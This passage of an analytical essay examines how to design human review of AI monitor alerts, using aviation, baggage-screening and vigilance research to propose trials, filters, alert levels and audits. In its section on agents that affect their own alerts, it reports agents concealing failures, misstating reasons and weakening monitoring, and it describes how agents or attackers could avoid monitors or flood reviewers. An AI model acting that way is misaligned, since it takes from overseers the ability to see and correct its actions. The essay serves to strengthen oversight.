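A randomized trial with people who review AI monitor alerts for their job could separate the effect of precision from the effect of the number of alerts. Managers could randomly assign 60 reviewers to three groups of 20.

| Group | Alerts per reviewer per day | True alerts per reviewer per five-day week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5% |
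| B | 40 | 2 | 1% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5% |

Groups A and B would receive the same number of alerts but with different precision. Groups A and C would have the same precision but different numbers of alerts, and group C would fill the remaining time with other work. Within each group, half the reviewers would receive the suspicious step and the user's instructions with each alert, while the others would have to find them in the record. A second phase could add urgent duties to test the effect of workload.

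The main measure would be the share of true alerts that reviewers acted on correctly, and the second would be how long they took. Over five weeks, groups B and C would each receive about 200 true alerts. That is roughly enough to distinguish a 90% response rate from an 80% one, though the result would be somewhat less certain because responses from the same reviewer would resemble each other. Testing whether making alerts easy to check changes the effect of precision would take longer or require more reviewers. The researchers would have to plant most of the true alerts and make them hard to recognize as tests.

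If false alerts make people stop responding, group B should do worse than group A even when checking is easy. If the effort of checking matters more, the gap should appear mainly among reviewers who have to search the record. If the problem is the number of alerts, groups A and B should respond about equally well, and group C should do better than both.

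## Whether findings about controllers hold for reviewers of AI

Until somebody runs such a trial, developers have to rely on evidence from aviation, which applies only as far as a reviewer's job resembles a controller's. The two jobs differ in at least six ways, and each difference makes a particular aviation finding less applicable to reviewers.

| | Air traffic controller | Reviewer of AI agents | Aviation result weakened |
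|---|---|---|---|
| View of the hazard | Already watching the traffic | Often learns of the case from the alert | No cry-wolf effect at five en route centers |
| How rare true cases are | 42–72% of alerts true at those centers | Perhaps fewer than 1% of alerts true | The same result |
| Feedback on outcomes | Soon sees how the aircraft passed | May never learn | Controllers' skill at dismissing only false alerts |
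| Time to act | Seconds | Minutes or hours for a finished run | The case for alerts that order an action |
| What counts as dangerous | Minimum distances set by rule | A matter of judgment | Counts of false alerts, and grading by severity |
| Influence over the alerts | Pilots gain nothing by avoiding them | An agent may hide its actions or weaken the monitor | Switching off alerts for routine traffic |

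### What the reviewer already knows

Wickens and colleagues attributed the absence of a cry-wolf effect to controllers watching the traffic themselves. Controllers do this because they give the instructions that keep aircraft apart. A safety reviewer did not give the agent its task and has to reconstruct what the agent did from the record of the run.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) predicts that people who review AI agents will lose their skills. It applies an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to step in. The mechanism is plausible, but this is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and does not measure how fast reviewers lose their skills.

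Developers who supervise their own agents still miss many defects, even though they know what they asked for and so should be better placed than a safety reviewer to find them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents whose work could contain silent defects. When their oversight failed, they had still run tests and inspected outputs, but had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A manager therefore could not have detected the failures from how busy or confident they were.

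*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they used the usual display, which lists every step. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The alarm experiments suggested that people keep responding when they can check an alarm easily, but these studies suggest that easier checking can save time without improving people's judgment.

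People also seem to take less care over an agent's actions than over its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. When developers did step in, they mostly did so to correct a misunderstood task and seldom to stop a risky action.

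Some users stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files (a few reports belong to both groups). The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often an unread approval does harm.

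Security analysts, who work through queues of mostly false alerts, may be the closest match to a safety team. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts under that pressure write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign. The last two habits make grading alerts risky, because reviewers may ignore a serious case that the software scores too low.

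*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, cites Anthropic's measurements of real use, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Interrupting without being asked is much like a controller turning an aircraft before the alert sounds. Some users may therefore develop an independent view of what their agents are doing, though the measurements don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

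Apart from the work on security analysts, this research is about people supervising agents they are using themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that reviewers of AI share the controllers' advantage, but it doesn't show how trained staff would handle a queue of alerts from a monitor.

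### Rare cases

A reviewer can open every alert promptly and still dismiss a true one, which is a different failure from the cry-wolf effect. Research on visual search suggests that such misses become more common as true cases become rarer, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In the founding experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

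*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before saying that one was present. In signal detection terms, they raised their threshold by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations, much as a developer can raise a monitor's. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

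The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria.

How rare bad cases are for a reviewer depends on the monitor's precision, which is the share of opened cases that are bad. At a base rate of 0.01%, the hypothetical monitor with the low threshold produces a queue in which 0.9% of cases are bad, close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment. With the high threshold, 4.8% are bad, within the range of 2–5% that most of the experiments used. The conflict alerts at the five en route centers were true about 55% of the time, near the 50% that these experiments use as their comparison condition. The controllers therefore responded steadily in conditions where researchers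 would not expect rarity to cause many misses.

If reviewers of the low-threshold queue opened every case but missed 30% of the true ones, they would act on about six of the nine each day. That is still more than the five in the high-threshold queue, so misses at this rate would weaken the case for a low threshold but not overturn it. The 30% is only a rough guide, because reading the record of a run for ten minutes is a very different task from scanning an image.

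### Learning from outcomes

Reviewers of AI have less opportunity than controllers to learn which alerts they can safely dismiss. A controller who dismisses a conflict alert can watch the two aircraft pass, and has thousands of chances to learn this way over a career. A reviewer who dismisses an alert about an agent may never hear of the case again. If the agent did something wrong, the harm may surface months later in another team's work.

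More feedback might not help, however. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned the right answer after every trial became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who received no feedback, by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people more strongly expect to find nothing next time. Telling reviewers after each dismissal that they were right could have the same effect.

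Without feedback, people can make the opposite mistake. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items into categories, and as one category became rarer, they began to include items they had earlier left out. A reviewer who sees few serious cases might similarly begin to treat ordinary shortcuts as misconduct. Search experiments have not reliably produced this effect, and it is unclear whether reviewing an agent's run is more like searching or sorting.

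Feedback on known bad cases avoids the first problem because it reminds people that bad cases exist. Airports have used this idea for years.

### Inserted test cases

Misses of rare targets have proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

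Airport security uses a related method called threat image projection. The software adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of some passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. Many countries require the practice (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The US Transportation Security Administration uses it to keep officers attentive and to measure how well each one performs, according to its page *Threat Image Projection*.

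Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether inserting known targets helps people find real ones. Students looked for a letter among similar letters, and the researchers mixed displays containing known targets with the ordinary displays. In all four experiments, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the third experiment (32 participants) and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the fourth (81 participants).

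The benefit was limited to the kind of target inserted. In the second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When every inserted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. This may be because people looked first at items that resembled the targets inserted most often, as eye tracking in the third experiment showed. If a developer tested reviewers only with agents that delete files, the reviewers might get no better at noticing an agent that misreports its results.

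The experiments also used a far higher share of test cases than an airport does. In the last three, a quarter of all displays were tests. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, studied a European airport where the software inserted a fake threat into the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports with such a system than at those without one. This suggests that a low rate may help too, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

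Buser and colleagues tested whether inserted images measure performance accurately. They compared 728 screeners' scores on about 1.2 million inserted images, shown over four years, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

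This is some of the strongest evidence in the field because it comes from professionals at work and compares detection of inserted images with detection of real objects. Screeners detected the inserted images more often, so a reviewer who catches 90% of test cases will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Buser and colleagues, citing Riz à Porta and colleagues, report that screeners at one airport found about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images.

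Measuring one person also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a score reliable enough to compare groups, and several hundred to decide fairly whether an individual needed retraining. A reviewer who opened 48 cases a day, 3% of them tests, would take about 14 weeks to see 100 tests. Tests at that rate would raise the share of bad cases in the low-threshold queue from 0.9% to nearly 4%.

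With immediate feedback, a screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no test image may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat. Buser and colleagues therefore consider covert tests necessary as well. A reviewer could make the same mistake if every serious case so far had been a drill.

Test cases may not be the best use of extra effort, either. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Tests can still be useful, since a second reader roughly doubles the work, but developers could have two people review their most serious alerts.

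Advice on AI has begun to include this practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends putting known-bad cases into the stream of requests that people approve and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a one-time version of this, and it exposed a failure that approval rates alone could not have revealed.

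### Time to act

Controllers and pilots together need at least 20 seconds to resolve a conflict, which is often most of the time they have. A reviewer of a finished run can usually spend ten minutes on it without making the outcome worse, so the reviewer has more time to check the evidence before deciding.

The argument for alerts that order an action is also weaker for finished runs, because there is nothing left to stop. A live agent, by contrast, can take many steps while a person reads the first alert, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce information faster than people can meaningfully review it. A developer can use cockpit-style alerts that order an action for live agents without using them for the queue of finished runs.

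### Deciding what is dangerous

Allendoerfer and colleagues note that FAA procedures set the minimum distance between aircraft, which varies with altitude and the type of aircraft and airspace. Researchers may have to judge whether a particular alert was true, but the standard is not in dispute.

No equivalent rule determines whether an agent's action is dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored how much reviewers might disagree. Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately hard to judge, including ambiguous actions such as installing a software package, disguised dangerous commands, and harmless commands that looked alarming.

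Turan then had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who applied rules strictly. The three reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if raters would agree on 50% of cases by chance and actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.26 / 0.50, or 0.52. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement.

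Agreement varied between pairs of reviewers. The cautious and rule-bound reviewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, while the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If a monitor had escalated all 125, its precision would have been 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's judgments and 64% by the cautious reviewer's.

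Precision is a much less reliable measure for AI monitors than for conflict alerts, because a team could double it by changing who labels the cases. Severity grades are also less reliable, because reviewers who disagree about whether an action is dangerous will probably disagree about how dangerous it is.

The 0.52 figure itself deserves little weight. No people labeled the actions, and Turan gave the simulated reviewers different attitudes to risk, so some of their disagreement came from the study's design. Human reviewers who shared a written policy might agree more. They would also agree on a larger share of cases in ordinary runs, most of which are harmless. Kappa would not necessarily rise, though, because chance agreement would also be higher.

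### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan also used the 125 actions to model a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. If ℓ is the number of cases the reviewer has handled, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that number, the reviewer catches everything. Each further case then lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 cases, 50% after 50, and 20% from 65 onward.

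A dangerous action gets through if the software allows it automatically or a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions means the software allows fewer dangerous ones, but it also tires the reviewer, who then approves more of them. Turan varied the escalation threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
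|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, safety is highest when only some cases are escalated to the reviewer. This supports the view that nuisance alerts do harm. Unlike the earlier cost calculation, the model also includes a reviewer whose performance depends on the number of alerts. But the result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and Turan tested no people. As Turan acknowledges, the model shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

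The best escalation rate is 64%, which for 125 actions gives the reviewer 80 cases, more than three times a capacity of 25. The rate is this high because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while every dangerous action the software approves automatically goes uncaught.

The peak also depends on the order of the cases. Extra escalations do harm in the model because harmless cases use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer always took the highest-scoring cases first, lowering the threshold would only add cases to the end of the queue, where they could not affect the earlier ones. The reviewer would catch at least a fifth of any dangerous actions among the added cases, so escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. A developer can sort finished runs this way, but live requests for approval come in whatever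 order the agent makes them, so Turan's warning applies mainly to live requests.

Field data suggest that performance declines much more gradually than in Turan's model, where the reviewer falls from 100% to 20% over 40 cases and never recovers. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for research on airport security, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then declined faster as the shift went on. CASRA adds that breaks can restore performance. However, Anthropic's coding testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Real reviewers may therefore start well below Turan's perfect score and tire at a rate that depends heavily on the task and on how often they rest.

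Evidence from outside the model also favors selecting cases. Jarmak reports that escalating selected cases caught more real problems than reviewing everything. This is consistent with a limit on reviewers' attention, though nobody has yet measured it.

### Agents that affect their own alerts

Air traffic controllers' conflict alerts are based on radar data, which pilots cannot change by describing their flights differently. Pilots on converging paths also want the alert to be right. An AI monitor, however, often relies on the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misstated the reasons for their actions or concealed failures in their reports. Some of OpenAI's agents have also weakened the monitoring. In such cases, the reviewer may receive no alert, or one that makes a serious case look routine.

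This weakness could grow over time because developers often train models on human feedback, which Mitchell and colleagues warn can reinforce poor oversight. If tired users approve harmful shortcuts without reading them, and developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, later agents may take the same shortcuts more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people or software can also overload reviewers on purpose.

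This difference matters most for the advice to silence alerts about routine activity. An air traffic facility can switch off conflict alerts over a military training area because no pilot will fly there to escape them. An agent that learns to finish its tasks without interruption may come to favor actions the monitor ignores, even if nothing in its training refers to the monitor. An AI developer has even more reason than the FAA to keep sampling silenced alerts, because the mix of runs that trigger them can change once people stop reading them.

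## An alert design for an AI monitor, worked through

How an alert should look and what it should trigger depend largely on how many cases people can read. Suppose the company with the hypothetical monitor keeps the low threshold, which flags nine of the ten seriously bad runs and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. The company's reviewers can study 60 cases a day, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each. If they picked 60 of the 1,009 alerts at random, they would find a true one about every other day.

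### A filter between the monitor and the reviewers

To shorten the queue, the company adds a filter, a second automated check that reads each flagged run before a person does. Suppose the filter keeps 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the filter | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

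The reviewers now get an average of about 59 alerts a day, which they can just manage. On about two days in five, more than 60 would arrive, and the lowest-scoring cases would have to wait.

This result assumes that the monitor and the filter make their mistakes independently. If the developer measured the 5% on ordinary harmless runs, it may not hold for the monitor's false alerts, because whatever caused the monitor to misclassify those runs may cause the filter to misclassify them too.

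AI models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

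effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

A much smaller correlation would ruin the filter. Let f be the monitor's false-positive rate (1%), g the filter's rate on ordinary harmless runs (5%), and φ the correlation between their mistakes on harmless runs. Then

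share of false alerts kept = g + φ × √(g(1 − g)(1 − f) / f)

| Correlation | False alerts kept | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 27% | about 270 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 48% | about 480 | 2% |
| 0.39 | 90% | about 900 | 0.9% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the reviewers would get more than four times as many alerts as they can read. At Kohli's 0.39, the filter would hardly be worth running. The 0.39 figure comes from a task that the models got wrong about a third of the time, so it may not apply to rare false alarms. Shared mistakes on bad runs do less damage, because the filter can only discard cases the monitor has already caught. If the same bad runs are easy for both programs to recognize, the filter will keep more than 95% of them.

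The developer can avoid the assumption by measuring the filter on alerts the monitor has actually raised, with people labeling a sample of the alerts it keeps and discards. Comparing the two programs' answers is a poor substitute. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an internally consistent error, there is no contradiction to find. The filter should also have information that the monitor lacked, such as the company's record of who owns a deleted folder, so that their mistakes are less alike. Adding a third model that reads the same text would probably help much less.

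### Three levels

The rest of the example assumes the filter works as hoped. The software then sorts the remaining alerts into three levels, like the graded alerts proposed for controllers. The split below is invented, but a developer could check a real one by labeling a few hundred past alerts.

| Level | True per day | False per day | Precision | Review time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 30 minutes |
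| 2 | 3 | 12 | 20% | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 1.6 | 36 | 4% | 6 minutes |

These times total 9.8 hours, so reviewers can spend five times as long on a level 1 case as on a level 3 case within the same working day. Each level has its own default, which applies until someone decides otherwise.

| Level | What belongs there | Default | Deadline | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong evidence of harm that nobody could undo | Pause the run | Open within 15 minutes, decide within an hour | Contain any harm, then stop the agent or release it with a written reason |
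| 2 | Strong evidence of harm that somebody could undo, or weaker evidence of something worse | Let the agent work, but hold anything it tries to delete, send or publish | Open within two hours, decide by the end of the shift | Approve, change or reject the held action |
| 3 | Weak evidence, or a run that has already finished | Add to a daily batch | Read by the end of the next working day | Dismiss with a reason, or move to a higher level |

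Some commercial products already let a reviewer change a held action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to confirm an action or return control so that the person can alter the action or add context before it runs. A reviewer who can correct a wrong file path, for example, doesn't have to either approve the mistake or stop useful work.

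Level 1 is precise enough that reviewers should take it seriously, as most students in the simulated chemical plant did when at least 70% of alarms were true. Level 3's precision of 4% is lower than any those experiments tested, so the design does not treat level 3 as an alarm. Reviewers instead read the batch during time scheduled for it.

The effect on reviewers is a better reason than cost to leave the lower levels unpaused. Assume again that half the bad runs would do $100,000 of damage before a reviewer could act on an ordinary alert. Pausing level 1 then prevents $200,000 of damage a day and causes two false stops, so it is worthwhile if each false stop costs less than $100,000. Pausing the runs in level 3 that are still going is worthwhile if each false stop costs less than about $2,200, and many interruptions would cost less than that. But it would also give reviewers up to 36 more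 false stops a day, and they might start releasing agents out of habit.

The pause also makes nights easier to staff. If level 1 alerts arrive evenly around the clock, four of the six will come outside an eight-hour working day, and an on-call reviewer woken four times a night would soon resent the system. A paused agent can usually wait until morning, so the 15-minute deadline should apply at night only when pausing does not contain the harm, for example when the agent has already sent a password outside the company.

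Level 3 alerts on live runs can wait for more evidence. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, the en route conflict probe reports a conflict 20 minutes ahead when the conflict is certain, but when it is doubtful, the probe may wait until as late as ten minutes before the event. The monitor could likewise hold a weak alert until the run ends, then drop it if the agent has restored the file it deleted. It should not drop an alert merely because the agent explained itself.

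### One alert, written out

Here is a level 1 alert for an invented case.

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Heading | **Level 1: deleting backups.** Agent paused at 14:06. Open by 14:21. |
| What the agent did | The user asked it to free disk space on a test server. It deleted temporary files, then tried to delete the nightly backups of the customer database. The pause stopped the command before it ran. |
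| Evidence | Step 3, the user's instruction: free space on the test server only. Step 209, system log: the backup folder belongs to the live database. Step 212: the delete command. |
| Confidence | About two in three alerts at this level are real. |
| Not known | Whether another copy of the backups exists. |
| Advised action | Keep the agent paused. Ask the database's owner about the folder. Release the agent only with the delete command removed. |
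| Full record | A link that opens the run at step 212. |

The heading names the hazard because controllers in tests by Kearney and colleagues responded faster to a spoken word than to beeps with several possible meanings. It gives the deadline as a clock time instead of a countdown. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest a bar that shows the time remaining, but controllers in one of their own studies thought a new bar of this kind would be too distracting.

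The evidence comes from the user's instruction and the system's logs, so the reviewer doesn't need to rely on the agent's explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use a harmless-looking summary to exploit people's trust in automation. The monitor's summary could also mislead reviewers, so each statement in it should point to a step they can open.

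The confidence line shows how often past alerts at the same level were true. Reviewers can interpret that more easily than a suspicion score of 91, and the developer can check its accuracy. At level 3 the line would show "about one in 24", which could encourage a tired reviewer to skip the case. The batch should therefore show that figure once, at the top, and list the most suspicious runs first.

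The advised action is the riskiest part of the alert. A reviewer may follow it without reading the evidence, and if the monitor's analysis of the run is wrong, the advice will be wrong too. For level 1, the advice should only be to keep the agent stopped and check something specific. The monitor should never recommend releasing an agent.

### Rules for running the queue

One problem should produce one alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend preventing several alarms from the same deviation. They cite an industrial standard that describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Two reviewers who need ten minutes per case would be overwhelmed by far fewer. If an agent tries five times to delete the same folder, the software should update the existing alert and show the number of attempts. The merged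 alert takes the highest level of anything in it. A new kind of action always starts a new alert, because otherwise an attempt to copy passwords could be hidden in an alert about untidy files.

An attacker might also flood the queue deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones to tire the reviewer. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with only 50 routine actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the numbers are only illustrative. As a simple remedy, the software pauses any run that raises more than five separate alerts in an hour and sends the reviewers a single level 1 case.

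Reviewers can snooze an alert at level 2 or 3, an idea borrowed from the FAA's researchers. They enter a reason, such as "user asked to empty this folder", and the alert returns if the agent does something the reason doesn't cover. The snooze ends when the run ends, and reviewers cannot snooze level 1 alerts. If reviewers keep giving the same reason, the developer should write it into the monitor's rules and test whether the change suppresses any true alerts.

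An empty queue should never be the only sign that the monitor has failed. If 59 alerts a day are spread evenly, a three-hour gap would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so it would strongly suggest a failure, but three hours is a long time to wait. The company should therefore send a staged bad run through the monitor and the filter to the reviewers' system every 15 minutes. If no alert comes out, a separate program that the agents cannot reach should page the on-call reviewer and pause every agent that can take irreversible actions. An outage belongs at level 1. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin rank equipment failures last, but reviewers have no equivalent of a radar display to keep watching.

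The company should also test the pause. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record that a person rejected an action but leave the agent able to carry it out. Once a week, the company should pause a staged agent in the middle of a task and confirm on the affected system, not just on the alert screen, that the agent stopped.

Two reviewers could split the ten hours of reading, taking about 30 cases each. They might work in one-hour blocks with breaks and spend the rest of the day on other tasks. Evidence for these limits is thin. Airport screeners and Anthropic's coding testers both did worse as a session went on, but neither result shows how long a block of reading agents' runs should be. Mitchell and colleagues recommend sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people and rotating them between tasks, including versions of a task with and without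 AI help. They also want the overseer not to benefit from approving the work, which rules out the user waiting for it.

At the end of a shift, the outgoing reviewer goes through four lists with the incoming one: paused agents, held actions, snoozed alerts with their reasons, and any faults in the monitor. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin similarly ask that controllers be able to see the status of suppressed alerts at handover. Each open case should also show earlier alerts about the same agent or system. OpenAI's staff lacked that history in June 2026, when they let a test continue that later led to a breach.

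### The Signal Design Handbook as a checklist

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's *Signal Design Handbook*, which the FAA funded, describes any alert by 15 properties in five groups. To improve an existing alert, at least three of the people who use it score each property from 0 (poorly designed) to 5 (perfectly designed). They choose the three or more properties that matter most and answer preset questions about them. One question about suppression, for instance, covers unauthorized ways of silencing the alert. Designers then build a prototype, the users score it, and the process repeats until the result is satisfactory. For a new alert, users first score each property's importance.

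The table applies the 15 properties to the hypothetical monitor. "Field" means evidence from people at work, "experiment" means a controlled test, and "analogy" means a practice or recommendation from another setting that still needs testing on reviewers of AI.

| Group | Property | Choice for this monitor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | Modality (which sense it uses) | Sound and screen for level 1, screen only for the others | Analogy: cockpit alerts |
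| How | Priority | Three levels | Experiment for likelihood, analogy for urgency and severity |
| How | Saliency (how noticeable it is) | Red for level 1 only | Analogy: cockpit alerts |
| How | Disruptiveness | Only level 1 interrupts other work | Analogy: graded alerts |
| What | Distinguishability | The heading names the hazard | Experiment with controllers |
| What | Exclusivity | Nothing else uses the level 1 sound | Analogy: controllers' alarms |
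| What | Familiarity | The layout stays the same when thresholds change | Analogy: interviews with controllers |
| What | Consistency | One layout for all agents | Analogy: controllers' alarms |
| What | Informativeness | The decisive step appears beside the user's instruction | Experiment: easy checking reduced the cry-wolf effect |
| Where | Location | The link opens at the decisive step | Analogy: alarms near the relevant display |
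| Where | Recipient | A safety reviewer, not the user | Experiment: most coding testers approved a dangerous command |
| When | Temporality (when it starts and stops) | Pause, hold or batch | Field: OpenAI's slow response in July 2026; analogy: collision-avoidance orders |
| When | Suppressibility | Snooze for levels 2 and 3 | Analogy: the FAA researchers' proposal |
| Why | Perceived accuracy | The alert shows how often its level is right | Experiment: likelihood alarms |
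| Why | Perceived reliability | A staged run every 15 minutes | Analogy: equipment checks |

Most of the list rests on analogy. Even the field data and experiments mostly concern students, controllers or pilots, so applying them to reviewers of AI also requires some analogy. The decision to send reviewers 50 false alerts a day rather than insist on near-perfect precision draws on the field study by Wickens and colleagues, although false alerts made up a much smaller share of the controllers' alerts in that study than they do at levels 2 and 3.

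The handbook's validation is also limited. Ruskin and Ruskin (2023) first tested their framework on the existing conflict alert. For *Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms*, they interviewed four controllers with an average of 21 years' experience. All four said that the 15 properties covered everything important about an alarm. They agreed much less about how important each property was, at a level the researchers call "fair". Three of the four put reliability among the three most important properties, yet all four said they would accept a high rate of false alarms to avoid a miss.

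In *Creation of a novel microburst alarm for Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Moore and colleagues (2024) used the framework to create an alarm for microbursts, sudden downdrafts that can force an aircraft into the ground. They interviewed two controllers in detail and built a prototype that adds a speeded-up voice calling "Microburst!" to the usual tone. They then asked 62 controllers at a national conference about it, and most agreed that it would work well. The handbook reports that the FAA will introduce the alarm nationally, and that the framework has also been used to design an alarm for aircraft that stray from their assigned path.

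These studies show that controllers can use the framework and like the results. The studies rely on controllers' opinions and do not measure whether people respond faster or miss fewer hazards with an alert designed this way. The framework is therefore useful as a checklist, but a high score is not evidence that an alert works. None of its 15 properties covers how many alerts a person receives in a day, a gap that matters for a queue of AI alerts but that the four controllers had no reason to notice.

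### The bad runs that still escape

Even if reviewers make no mistakes, about 1.45 of the ten bad runs each day get through, or about 530 a year. The monitor fails to flag one, and the filter wrongly discards an average of 0.45.

Reading random runs is a hopeless way to find them. About 99,941 runs a day never reach a reviewer, and 1.45 of those are bad. If auditors read 60 of them a day, they would find

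60 × 1.45 / 99,941 ≈ 0.00087 bad runs a day

or one roughly every three years. A year of finding nothing would be little comfort either. After 21,900 clean checks, the auditors could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14 bad runs a day were escaping, nearly ten times the expected number.

Auditors are much better at finding the runs the monitor missed if they review those it was least certain about. The last row of the table below assumes that half of the missed runs score just under the monitor's threshold.

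| Where auditors read 60 runs a day | Runs there per day | Bad runs there per day | They find one about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs that reviewers never see | 99,941 | 1.45 | 3 years |
| Alerts that the filter discarded | 950 | 0.45 | 35 days |
| Runs just below the monitor's threshold | 1,000 | 0.5 | 33 days |

A sensible daily mix would be 25 discarded alerts, 25 runs from just below the threshold and 10 random runs. This would find a bad run about every six weeks. The random checks will rarely find anything, but only they could reveal an agent whose misconduct gets a very low score. If some new habit produced hundreds of bad runs a day that the monitor did not recognize, ten random checks a day would find one within weeks. But 60 audits a day would double the reviewers' workload. With 20 audits a day in the same proportions, the company would find a bad run about every four months.

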